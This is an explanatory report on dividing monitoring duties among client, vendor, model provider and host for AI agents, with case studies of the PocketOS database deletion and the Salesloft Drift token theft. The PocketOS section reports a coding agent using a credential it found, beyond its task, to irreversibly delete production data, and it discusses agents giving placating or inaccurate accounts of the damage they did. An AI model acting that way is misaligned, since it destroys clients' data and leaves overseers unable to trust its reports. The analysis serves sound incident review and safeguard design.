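# Who monitors an AI agent that works across organizational boundaries

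## The parties, their records and the duties to be divided

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, calling tools and other computer systems. Firms use agents to write code, process documents, answer customers and update business records. Many firms buy their agents. The seller then runs software that reads and changes things inside the buyer's systems, often using a third company's AI model and data stored on a fourth company's servers. Monitoring such an agent means knowing what it did and why, and being able to stop it. Usually, none of the four companies can do all of that alone.

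*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a next step, the agent acts through one of its tools, the result comes back, and the loop repeats. Software called the harness turns the model's text into real actions and feeds the results back to the model as text. When a firm buys an agent, one company often runs the model and another runs the harness, so the agent's planning and its actions leave traces in different places.

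### The four parties

The client is the firm that has bought or adopted the agent, which acts in the client's systems or on its behalf. The vendor builds or operates the agent and sells it to the client. The model provider makes the underlying AI model and usually runs it too, in which case the vendor's software sends text to the provider over the internet and gets text back. The host platform is another firm's service, such as a cloud host or a sales database, that holds the client's data or systems.

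These are roles, and one company can play several. The agent products that Reid and colleagues list include OpenAI Presence, from a company that makes its own models, and Microsoft Copilot Studio, from a company that also hosts the mail and documents of many of its customers. Some vendors send engineers to work inside the client's organization and tailor the agent there. Buying lets a firm use agents without having the expertise to build them. It also means that the client may have nobody on staff who could make sense of the agent's logs. (The EU AI Act has its own words, "provider" for the firm that places an AI system on the market and "deployer" for the firm that uses it under its authority. Here those are usually the vendor and the client.)

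### What an agent does that other hosted software does not

Firms have rented software from other firms for decades, and the sellers have always kept logs. In an ordinary accounting program, a person chooses the action and a programmer has already decided what the program will do, so a log line showing that a named clerk pressed "save" on a supplier's record is a nearly complete account of the event.

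An agent's actions are determined by its model's output, which depends on the vendor's instructions, the user's request, and any emails or web pages the agent has just read. The same agent with the same settings can act differently from one day to the next because it read a different attachment. To explain what it did, someone needs the text that went into the model and the text that came out.

How much this matters depends on the agent. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, Singapore's digital and media regulator, distinguishes an agent's action-space (the tools and systems it may use, and whether it may change data or only read it) from its autonomy (how freely it may choose its own steps). An agent that can only read data and follows a fixed procedure is closer to ordinary software than one that can write to a database and use its own judgment. The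 framework acknowledges that most of the underlying risks are old ones, such as software flaws, invented answers and malicious instructions hidden in a document. But an invented account number in a payment system causes a financial loss, which is more serious than the nuisance of an invented answer in a chat window.

Most sign-in systems assume that each account belongs to one individual whose permissions rarely change. IMDA notes that this assumption poorly suits an agent that works for several people with different permissions. It recommends giving every agent its own identity, which the firm can tie to a responsible person or department. An easier practice is to have the agent sign in through a service account, which belongs to a program and which several programs may share.

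### One change and four logs

In an invented example, a wholesaler, the client, has bought an invoice agent that reads its invoice mailbox, matches invoices to orders and keeps supplier records current. The vendor runs the agent, using a model from a model provider. The wholesaler's accounting system is on a host platform, which the agent enters with an access token. This is a digital credential that lets software act in another system without a password. The token belongs to a service account named "svc-invoice". At 10:02 on a Tuesday, the agent changes the bank details of one supplier, a timber merchant. The next payment run is at 16:00.

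| Party | What its log shows | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 10:01: a call from the vendor's account. Input: the vendor's instructions and the text of an email with a letter attached. Output: a request to use the "update supplier" tool with a new account number. | Whether the vendor's software carried out the request. Anything that happened in the accounting system. |
| Vendor | 10:01: the agent opens an email that announces new bank details. Planned step: bring the supplier's record into line with the letter. 10:02: tool call sent; reply, "accepted". | Whether the letter is genuine. Whether the accounting system held the change for approval. Whether a payment followed. |
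| Host platform | 10:02: a request with a valid token for svc-invoice, from a certain network address. One supplier record changed. | The email, the planned step, and any sign of whether the wholesaler wanted the change. |
| Client | 10:02: bank details of the timber merchant changed by svc-invoice, with the old number and the new one. 16:00: €41,500 paid to the new number. | Whether the agent or some other program used the account. The reason for the change. |

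The vendor's and model provider's logs make up the vendor-side record, which covers instructions, model output, planned steps and tool calls. The logs of the client and its host platform make up the client-side record, which covers sign-ins, data read, changes made and the account used. The vendor-side record shows why the agent acted but may not show what the action changed. The client-side record shows the change under the name of a service account, without the reason for it. The email is in the wholesaler's own mailbox, but nothing there links it to the change.

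The model provider sees only part of an agent's activity. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the accounts behind them, assumes a provider that logs the input, output, time, session and account of every call. Even that provider does not observe the agent's tools, its surroundings or what it does in the outside world.

Suppose that the wholesaler's bookkeeper notices the new account number at 15:00. There are at least four possible explanations: the timber merchant changed banks, a fraudster forged the letter, the agent miscopied a digit from a genuine letter, or a thief stole the token and made the change without the agent. The client's log entry is the same in every case. The vendor's log can be used to check the last two quickly, since a copying error would appear as a mismatch between the letter and the tool call, and a thief's change would have no tool call. But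 a genuine letter and a good forgery leave identical traces in all four logs, so the wholesaler, which has the timber merchant's phone number, has to call and check.

Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases in which nobody can connect the records held by different firms. They are describing interactions between agents of different organizations, but a single bought agent can cause the same break because its reasons and its effects are recorded in different companies' logs. Technical remedies exist, such as a code passed along with each task so that the firms can match their records, but they work only if somebody keeps those records.

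### Six duties inside one word

"Monitoring" loosely covers at least six jobs: recording what the agent does, watching the records, giving others access to them, stopping the agent, notifying others, and investigating afterwards. A contract that assigns "monitoring" to the vendor may well cover only one or two of these.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for records of the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that interprets the model's text, because any of them can cause an incident. The monitoring guidelines in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add the model version, the configuration, a dated history of changes to tools and safeguards, and tamper-evident storage. The history is easy to overlook, but if the vendor moved its invoice agent to a new model on Monday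 night, investigators will not be able to tell from Tuesday's log alone why the agent began to misread account numbers.

Somebody must then look at the records while there is still time to act. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI providers do this in layers: fast automatic filters on each input and output, slower and more thorough analysis of whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of accumulated logs. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorized access or repeated failed tool calls. Neither alert would have gone off at 10:02, because the token was valid and the call succeeded. A useful alert here would be an accountant's rule, such as "new bank details and a payment due the same day". It would have to run on the client-side record.

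Giving access to records is a separate duty from keeping them. The vendor's log of the invoice task contains the wholesaler's own email, which the vendor has little reason to withhold from the wholesaler. It also contains the vendor's instructions to the model, which the vendor may regard as a trade secret. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers and deployers be ready to give investigators fuller ones. They also suggest storing logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Storage time matters even for the invoice agent, because if the bookkeeper notices nothing, the first sign of trouble may be a call from an unpaid timber merchant weeks later.

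Each of the four parties can stop something different. The wholesaler can disable the service account, which shuts the agent out of the accounting system but may leave it able to read the mailbox through another token. The host platform can cancel the token. The vendor can suspend the agent for this client or for every client. The model provider can cut off the vendor's account, which also cuts off all of the vendor's customers. Any of these actions may serve as containment (keeping an incident from spreading), but none of them restores the old account number before 16:00.

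A stop order also has to reach the agent. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The owner then has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

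Notifying is the duty to inform the client, the vendor's other customers and sometimes a public authority. A vendor that discovers a copying fault knows of it before any other client does. Statute may not help much, because the EU AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. If the bookkeeper corrects the number at 15:00, there is no harm to report under that definition. Any duty to warn the other clients would have to come from elsewhere, most likely the contract.

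The remaining duty is to investigate incidents. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into factors in the system (such as training data), factors in its context (such as hidden malicious instructions or the tools it can use), and the agent's own errors, such as misreading a request. A forged letter is a contextual factor, while a miscopied digit is an agent error. An investigator who has only the client-side record cannot determine which of the two happened, and so cannot advise the wholesaler whether to train its staff or replace its vendor.

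### Where the duties fall at present

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed regulations, international standards and governance frameworks, and found that these typically give primary responsibility for monitoring to the organizations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems. But in the invoice example, the model provider, the vendor and the client all fit that description, and each would monitor using the data it has. They also observe that signs of an incident can be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, with no single actor able to see them all. They list how these actors should share the work as an open problem.

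Two further findings in the same paper suggest that the gaps are real. It cites a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. That percentage may not carry over to agents working in a client's accounts, but the unpaid timber merchant is this kind of reporter. The paper also compares the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly cover what it calls downstream attribution, roughly the means to trace or observe a model's outputs once other firms are using them. Some of the other nine developers may do more than they publish.

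Version 1.0 of IMDA's framework, from January 2026, is more definite. Organizations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, including agents they buy. IMDA advises them to set out each party's duties in the contract and to check whether the vendor's product logs tool calls and access history. If it does not, they should consider using another solution, building their own, or narrowing the agent's task, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data. This advice is sensible, but it makes the client answerable for an agent whose reasons are recorded in another organization's log, and a small wholesaler may not have the bargaining power to obtain them.

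Many firms have not divided monitoring duties even among their own departments. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering, in which 38% said their organization had not clearly defined who owns and is accountable for monitoring AI. The survey's sponsor, Splunk, is a Cisco company that sells monitoring software and so benefits from a worrying result, but the finding is plausible. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article about the same survey, gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal system thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance fault, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. Because both teams work for the same company, they can easily compare what they see, which is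 usually harder for a client and its vendor.

### Four possible arrangements

The client itself can monitor the agent. It bears the loss when a payment goes to the wrong account, and it knows what is normal in its own business, such as that a particular timber merchant has kept the same bank for eleven years. It can also block the agent from its systems without anyone's permission.

Another option is to leave monitoring to the vendor. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that whoever runs an agent sees its inputs and outputs by default, and can therefore watch it in real time and keep logs. A vendor also sees the same agent working for many clients, so it can fix a fault found at one client for all of them.

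The client and vendor may instead both monitor the agent under agreed terms. One firm's records show the reason for a change and the other's show its effect, so together they can catch problems that either would miss alone. Terms written in advance also settle who calls whom and who may suspend the agent, so the firms don't have to negotiate this during an incident.

A third firm can also monitor the agent. One example is a managed security provider, which clients pay to watch their systems for attacks and, with their agreement, respond to them. It can staff a night shift that a wholesaler could not afford, and it has no product of its own to defend when the vendor's agent is at fault. If both sides send it their records, it may be the only party able to follow the whole sequence from the letter to the payment.

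## PocketOS, April 2026: a coding agent deletes a client's database

On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's developers were using Cursor, a coding agent from Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The database held customers' live bookings and was hosted by Railway, a cloud provider. The client, the agent vendor, the model provider and the host platform were therefore four separate firms.

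The founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and most of the public story comes from it. Crane wrote on a Saturday about "yesterday afternoon", which makes the date 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date. Some reports give 25 April, including a trade article reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The reprint has the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

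### One request

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a block of storage. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for every operation in the company's Railway account. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token, a delete command and the volume's identifier. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the production database and its backups, which were both stored on that volume.

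Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central part of this. It prints the same command and explains that Railway's system carried out the request, as it would for any automated script, because the request had a valid token. The events before the request (the task, the mismatch, the search for a token) are known only from PocketOS.

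Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

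PocketOS went about two days without its complete data, which came back on Sunday, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News. Many reports, including the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describe a 30-hour outage, but that figure is roughly the time between the incident and Crane's post. When Crane wrote the post, PocketOS was running again without three months of data, and Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data. Cooper and Crane both told ABC that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. If so, most of the delay was spent reaching someone who could act.

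Railway had a copy of the data all along. It keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, Abdelwahab explains, and the delete command had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on the dashboard. PocketOS could see only the dashboard. It also could not have counted on Railway to restore the data. When another customer asked for deleted data in the support thread *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, Railway answered, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions."

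### The agent's explanation

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply a confession, and headlines around the world used the word.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model asked an accusing question generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and Live Science notes that agents are known to placate users. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) measured how well agents report their own damage. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent caused damage, it left no usable account, mostly because it ran out of turns first. At least 4% of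 the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. The study tested small models far weaker than Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not carry over. But the problem is familiar enough that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary code to inspect the final state of each test system and ignored what the agents reported.

The safety rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. A sensible employee would have extended the rule to cover the deletion, but the agent quoted no rule that explicitly forbade it, and may not have had one.

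What the model wrote before the request would be much better evidence, because it would show whether the agent had identified the volume as a staging volume or had never considered the question. PocketOS may have part of this text in its Cursor session, and Cursor and Anthropic may have more. None of it appeared in the coverage that followed.

### Review afterwards and checks beforehand

Monitoring can mean reviewing an action after it happens, when a system logs it, a rule raises an alert, and a person investigates. It can also mean checking an action before it runs, when a person or program must approve it. As the timeline shows, only a check beforehand could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. The one-minute alert is hypothetical, and one minute is fast for an alert.

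| Time | Event | What a person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | The agent finds the token and composes the command. | Refuse the command, if the software asks first. |
| 0 seconds | Railway accepts the request. | Nothing. |
| 9 seconds | The database is gone. | Cancel the token, in case the agent deletes more. |
| 1 minute | An alert reaches a developer's phone. | The same, and call Railway. |
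| Within 10 minutes | Crane writes to Railway's chief executive. | Ask for recovery. |
| More than 30 hours | Railway has no answer yet. | Rebuild bookings by hand. |
| Sunday | Railway restores the data. | |

Even someone watching the screen at the time could not have stopped the deletion, because it was a single request with no later step to interrupt. An alert is useful when there is time to act before the harm occurs, as with the wholesaler's invoice agent, where six hours passed between the change of bank details and the payment.

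Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours before carrying them out, but the older route that the agent used did not. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now applies the same delay to every deletion. The agent's request would still be accepted today, but somebody would have two days to notice and cancel it.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a case in which three developers on one team had switched off their agents' requests for approval of each command because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents then deleted tables in production. A review found the deletions harmless because both tables were scratch tables that the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild, and the company recorded no security incident. If the tables had held customer data, the logs would have recorded the deletions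 just as completely but could not have prevented them by themselves.

Experiments support checking first. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline tests, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. Agents built on five current models went wrong in the same way 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the model, but no more than 1% of the time in the controls. Requiring the user to confirm the action reduced the harm to zero. Filters that look for dangerous wording did worse, since a rephrased attack could get past them. These results probably overstate the benefit of confirmation a little, because real developers get tired of the prompts and turn them off, as the three above did.

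The same experiments tested an easier measure, adding a warning to the text the agent reads. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of equal length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. At PocketOS, the useful warning would have been that the volume held production data and that deleting it would also delete its backups. Railway was the firm best placed to give that warning.

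### Who could have imposed the check

| Firm | Record it had or probably had | Check it could have imposed | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (client) | The agent's session, its own project rules, the file containing the token | A narrower token, no production token on the machine, approval of each command | Crane's post, which blames Cursor and Railway |
| Cursor (vendor) | Instructions, tool calls and model output that passed through its service | Blocked network access, approval prompts | None in the coverage that week |
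| Anthropic (model provider) | The model's input and output, if stored | Training the model to ask before destructive actions | None in the coverage that week |
| Railway (host platform) | The request, the token used and the deletion | Confirmation, a delay, narrower tokens by default | A blog post and statements by Cooper |

Leib asked both Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither company seemed to have addressed its part in the deletion.

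Railway's log would not have identified the agent. Railway's *Audit Logs* lists what each entry records: the type of event, the time, the project, the data changed and the actor, who can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's own system. There is no category for agents, so an agent using a customer's token presumably appears as the customer. Railway keeps entries for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on the next and 18 months for large companies. PocketOS's plan is not public, but on the cheapest plans the entry for the deletion would have expired on Sunday afternoon, at about the time the data was restored.

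It is harder to establish what Cursor would have allowed. Cursor's *Terminal*, documentation from about two weeks after the incident, describes a default in which the agent runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that lets it read files but blocks network access. Even if a user turns on network access, the standard list of permitted sites does not include Railway's. Under those settings, the agent could have found the token, but its request would have failed, and Cursor would have prompted the user to skip the command or run it without restrictions. The user can also choose "Ask Every Time" or turn off the prompts with "Run Everything".

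PocketOS may have chosen a looser setting, or someone may have approved the command. The sandbox may also have been missing from the installed version, worked differently in it, or failed. Crane's post mentions safety rules in the project's configuration but not which mode the agent was running in. Knowing the mode would settle much of the argument between client and vendor.

Cursor has since changed its default run mode. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* introduces a mode in which a second AI model reviews any command that is neither on the user's approved list nor able to run in the sandbox. The model compares the command with the user's request and can block it, so it might well have blocked a volume deletion during a staging task. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor's documentation presented this mode as the default by 23 June. Cursor warns that the second model can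 block safe commands and allow harmful ones, and that users should not treat it as a security boundary.

### Whose failure it was

Many readers blamed PocketOS. The blog post *AI didn't delete your database, you did* criticizes Crane's account for lacking accountability. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, asks why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. Crane answered such critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it", as quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

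That distinction does not help much in practice. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a database where agents had only limited permissions. Most of the models they tested rarely came across it, but one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it, mostly to make a change that its own account could not. A firm should assume that an agent may use any credential it can read. Crane concedes part of the point in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But Crane also compares the vendors' safeguards to car airbags that turn out not to exist, and asks whether the driver is to blame.

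The case against Cursor is that it advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Crane lists earlier complaints, including a December 2025 bug in a mode that was supposed to stop the agent from changing anything. This case may be right, but it is hard to judge without knowing the settings. The incident does show that written rules are a poor safeguard on their own. Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two earlier deletions, at SaaStr in July 2025 and DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In all three, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived because of a layer the agent could not reach.

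The evidence against Railway is stronger because Railway supplied much of it. The company already considered deletions dangerous enough to delay by 48 hours when a person clicked a button, but it did not apply the delay to requests from programs. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full powers, because narrower types existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The defence is that automated scripts depend on valid requests being carried out at once. A delay breaks far fewer scripts than a confirmation prompt would, and Railway added one within days.

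A narrower token would also have prevented the deletion, and PocketOS could have created one without help if it had known to. But unlike the other safeguards, the host's check works whatever software holds the token, including a different vendor's agent or a thief's script. The host also has to fix the delete command only once, instead of relying on the client to set every token's permissions correctly.

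None of this settles who pays for the losses. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyzes the incident as an insurer might, separates PocketOS's own loss of data and revenue from any claims by its customers, which would depend on what PocketOS had promised them. The rental companies had not chosen Cursor or Railway and probably had a contract only with PocketOS. Contract clauses on the agent's authority could also affect who pays, though no clause would have stopped the request. Crane had contacted lawyers by the Saturday.

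## Salesloft Drift, August 2025: a vendor's agent credentials used against its clients

In August 2025, an intruder used tokens that hundreds of companies had deliberately given to an AI agent, unlike the PocketOS token, which nobody had meant the agent to have. The agent took no part in the intrusion. It was Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pass likely buyers to the sales team. Its vendor, Salesloft, makes sales software. For most of the affected companies, the host platform was Salesforce, whose online database holds its customers' sales contacts and often their support correspondence.

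### Why the intruder looked like the agent

Drift, a chatbot that records sales leads, needs a token to write to a client's Salesforce account. According to the setup steps in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices, an administrator at the client clicks "Connect Account" in Drift, signs in to Salesforce and authorizes the connection. Salesforce then issues tokens under OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to another, and Drift stores them. They include a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for new access tokens without the administrator signing in again. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools in this or a similar way, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*.

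An ordinary OAuth token works for whoever presents it. Unless the client has set further limits, Salesforce checks only that the token is valid, then logs the visit under the name of the application it issued the token to. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two clients of the security company Darktrace whose logs recorded the intruder's sign-ins with Drift as the application. Giving each agent its own identifier would not have helped, because the intruder had the agent's credentials.

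The theft would have worked against any connected application, with or without AI. It matters for agents because a vendor that runs one agent for many clients holds working tokens for all of them.

### Ten days of theft and a week of warnings

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the campaign (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder, whom Google labels UNC6395, copied records out of one Salesforce account after another and then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), while Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers".

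On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. It is unclear which company noticed the theft first. Salesloft wrote in its first notice, "Today, we detected a security issue in the Drift application." *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Supply Chain Incident Response* (2025), by Rubrik, an affected client, credits Salesforce with detecting unusual Drift activity, though both accounts may be right.

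The first notice asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had already stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Many clients therefore learned of the theft in stages or late. Salesloft told PagerDuty, which makes software for handling outages, of a "potential" issue on 20 August and of the actual compromise on 23 August, according to *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data* (Parekh, 2025). Salesforce told Rubrik on 22 August. The web host Pantheon learned only on 28 August, according to *Salesloft Drift Breach*, an unsigned tracker of affected companies. The contract usually sets how quickly a vendor must tell its clients.

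Salesloft also told clients in that first notice, and again the following week, that the problem did not affect anyone who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues at Google corrected this. The intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email, and on 9 August had used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The researchers now advised clients to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. For eight days, Salesloft had been telling companies that used Drift only with their email that they were safe. The software company Elastic was never notified that it was affected, but searched its own systems and found one exposed mailbox.

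### What one client's logs held

The most detailed client report comes from Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company that used Drift on its website and kept its customers' support cases in Salesforce. The intruder first signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next few days, the intruder listed the types of record in the account, counted them, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. At 11:11 on 17 August, it started a bulk export, which copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. It then deleted the export job to hide what it had done.

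The logs that remained were still enough for Cloudflare to reconstruct all this. In the stolen text it found 104 Cloudflare access tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests, and it replaced every one. But nobody at Cloudflare acted on the logs until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted the company on 23 August, eleven days after the first sign-in and six after the export. Cloudflare writes that it had no indication its own systems might be affected when Salesloft disconnected Drift on 20 August.

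Cloudflare could not determine from its own records how the tokens had left Salesloft, or where the intruder had found a Cloudflare customer's token that it tried unsuccessfully to use on 9 August. That token may have come from data stolen from another Drift client.

Many Salesforce customers would have had fewer logs to search. Salesforce's *An Architect's Guide to Event Monitoring*, which describes the service as of its Winter '26 release, lists a login history kept for six months as standard. More detailed logs are a paid extra, without which larger customers get seven types of event log, each kept for one day. Larsen and colleagues asked clients to search the detailed logs for unusual activity by the account that Drift used and for the queries it had run. A client without the paid logs that heard the news on 23 August could no longer download its event logs for 17 August. It could tell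 that Drift's account had signed in, but not what the intruder had read through it. Google's researchers also advised clients to open a support case with Salesforce to get the intruder's queries, so Salesforce evidently had records that some of its customers lacked.

### Telling the agent from the thief

| Record | What it could hold about the theft | What someone needed in order to recognize it |
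|---|---|---|
| Client's login history | Drift signed in, at a certain time, from a certain network address | A list of the addresses that Drift really uses |
| Client's detailed event logs | The counting, the bulk export, the deleted job | Knowledge of what Drift normally does |
| Vendor's log of Drift's own activity | Nothing, because the intruder connected straight to Salesforce | The host platform's log, to find requests that Drift never made |
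| Host platform's logs for all its customers | The same few addresses using many companies' Drift tokens | Somebody looking across customers |

A log entry that records only that the agent signed in is no help here, because it would look the same if a thief had used the agent's credentials. The network address is much more useful because Drift connected from a fixed set of addresses. After the theft, Salesloft told clients to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect.

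One client, Okta, which sells sign-in software, had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from approved IP addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) recounts that the intruder tried the stolen token from another address and failed. The restriction had blocked these attempts before Okta knew about them; it found them only when it searched its logs after hearing news of the attack. Drift's addresses had been available before the attack, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), so other clients could have done the same. Few companies set such limits, however. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, says in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that setting them can take days or weeks of testing, and many host platforms do not offer them at all.

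Zscaler, another security company, had no such limit. It had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. Any use of the token in August should have triggered an alert, but the first alert came from Salesforce, a week after the theft had ended.

Unusual behaviour can also be a sign that an agent's credentials are being misused. A sales chatbot has little reason to count every support case, export them all and delete the export job. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), advising victims of a later theft through a different application, suggests an alert whenever the number of records processed in one session is more than two standard deviations above the client's normal level. Such an alert could have caught the export at Cloudflare, though probably not before it finished. Detecting the counting and listing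 in the preceding days would have been better.

Darktrace's software flagged the intrusion at its two clients, according to Foulger, who works there. At one of them, on 18 August, less than a minute passed between sign-in and deletion. The software suggested disabling the account, but the client had set it to wait for a person to confirm. As at PocketOS, no one could realistically have answered in time.

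Bradbury prefers a technical fix that doesn't rely on alerts. Under a standard called DPoP, a token works only with a secret key held by the program that requested it, so a copied token is useless without the key. This would have stopped the thief if the key was stored somewhere the thief couldn't copy it. But the thief was inside Drift's own cloud environment and might have been able to copy the key too.

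### What a firm with many clients can see

On 17 August the intruder used the address 208.68.36.90 to export Cloudflare's support cases. The same address appears in the logs of both Darktrace clients, on 17 and 18 August. Each company on its own saw an unfamiliar address with a valid token, which could have meant that Salesloft had moved Drift to a new server. Salesforce could have seen requests from that address using one company's token after another's, repeating the same queries and deleting the same kind of job. Google's list of indicators for the whole campaign, which had 700 or more potential victims, contains only 20 addresses.

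Salesloft could have detected the theft the same way the invoice vendor could detect a stolen token, by looking in Salesforce's log for Drift requests that were missing from Salesloft's own log. But this works only if someone compares the two firms' logs.

A host platform or vendor that can see a pattern across clients may not be watching for it. Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the cancellation of the tokens, and most of the clients whose dates are public waited at least two more days for a clear warning. The case supports giving the host platform or vendor a duty to look across clients, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so quickly without one.

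### Cancelling everyone's tokens

Each client could cancel its own Drift token, but only once it knew of the problem. Workday, a maker of personnel software, invalidated Drift's tokens as soon as it heard. A vendor or host platform can cancel every client's token together, without waiting for 700 security teams to learn of the problem. Google's researchers told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google cancelled the tokens for Drift Email on 28 August and switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace.

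The token cancellation on 20 August covered only Salesforce. Some clients had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Salesloft could not cancel those centrally, so it asked the clients to do it themselves, service by service. Cancelling tokens also does nothing about data that the thief has already copied. Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, told CyberScoop that the company revoked its token at once, "even though it didn't really matter by that point".

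Asking clients to reconnect straight away was questionable. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September. Any client that followed the first notice would have put a new token into a system that Salesloft had not yet secured.

About a week after the first cancellation, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection altogether, and soon afterwards it disabled every other Salesloft connection too, according to Salesloft's notice of 29 August, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). Salesloft objected that there was no sign of malicious activity in its main product. Clients could not move records between the two systems and lost the use of Salesloft's sales forecasts for over a week. Salesforce had good reason to be cautious because the investigation had barely begun, but much of the disruption fell on clients, who had no part in the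 decision. Salesloft took Drift itself offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

### Where the breach began, and what followed

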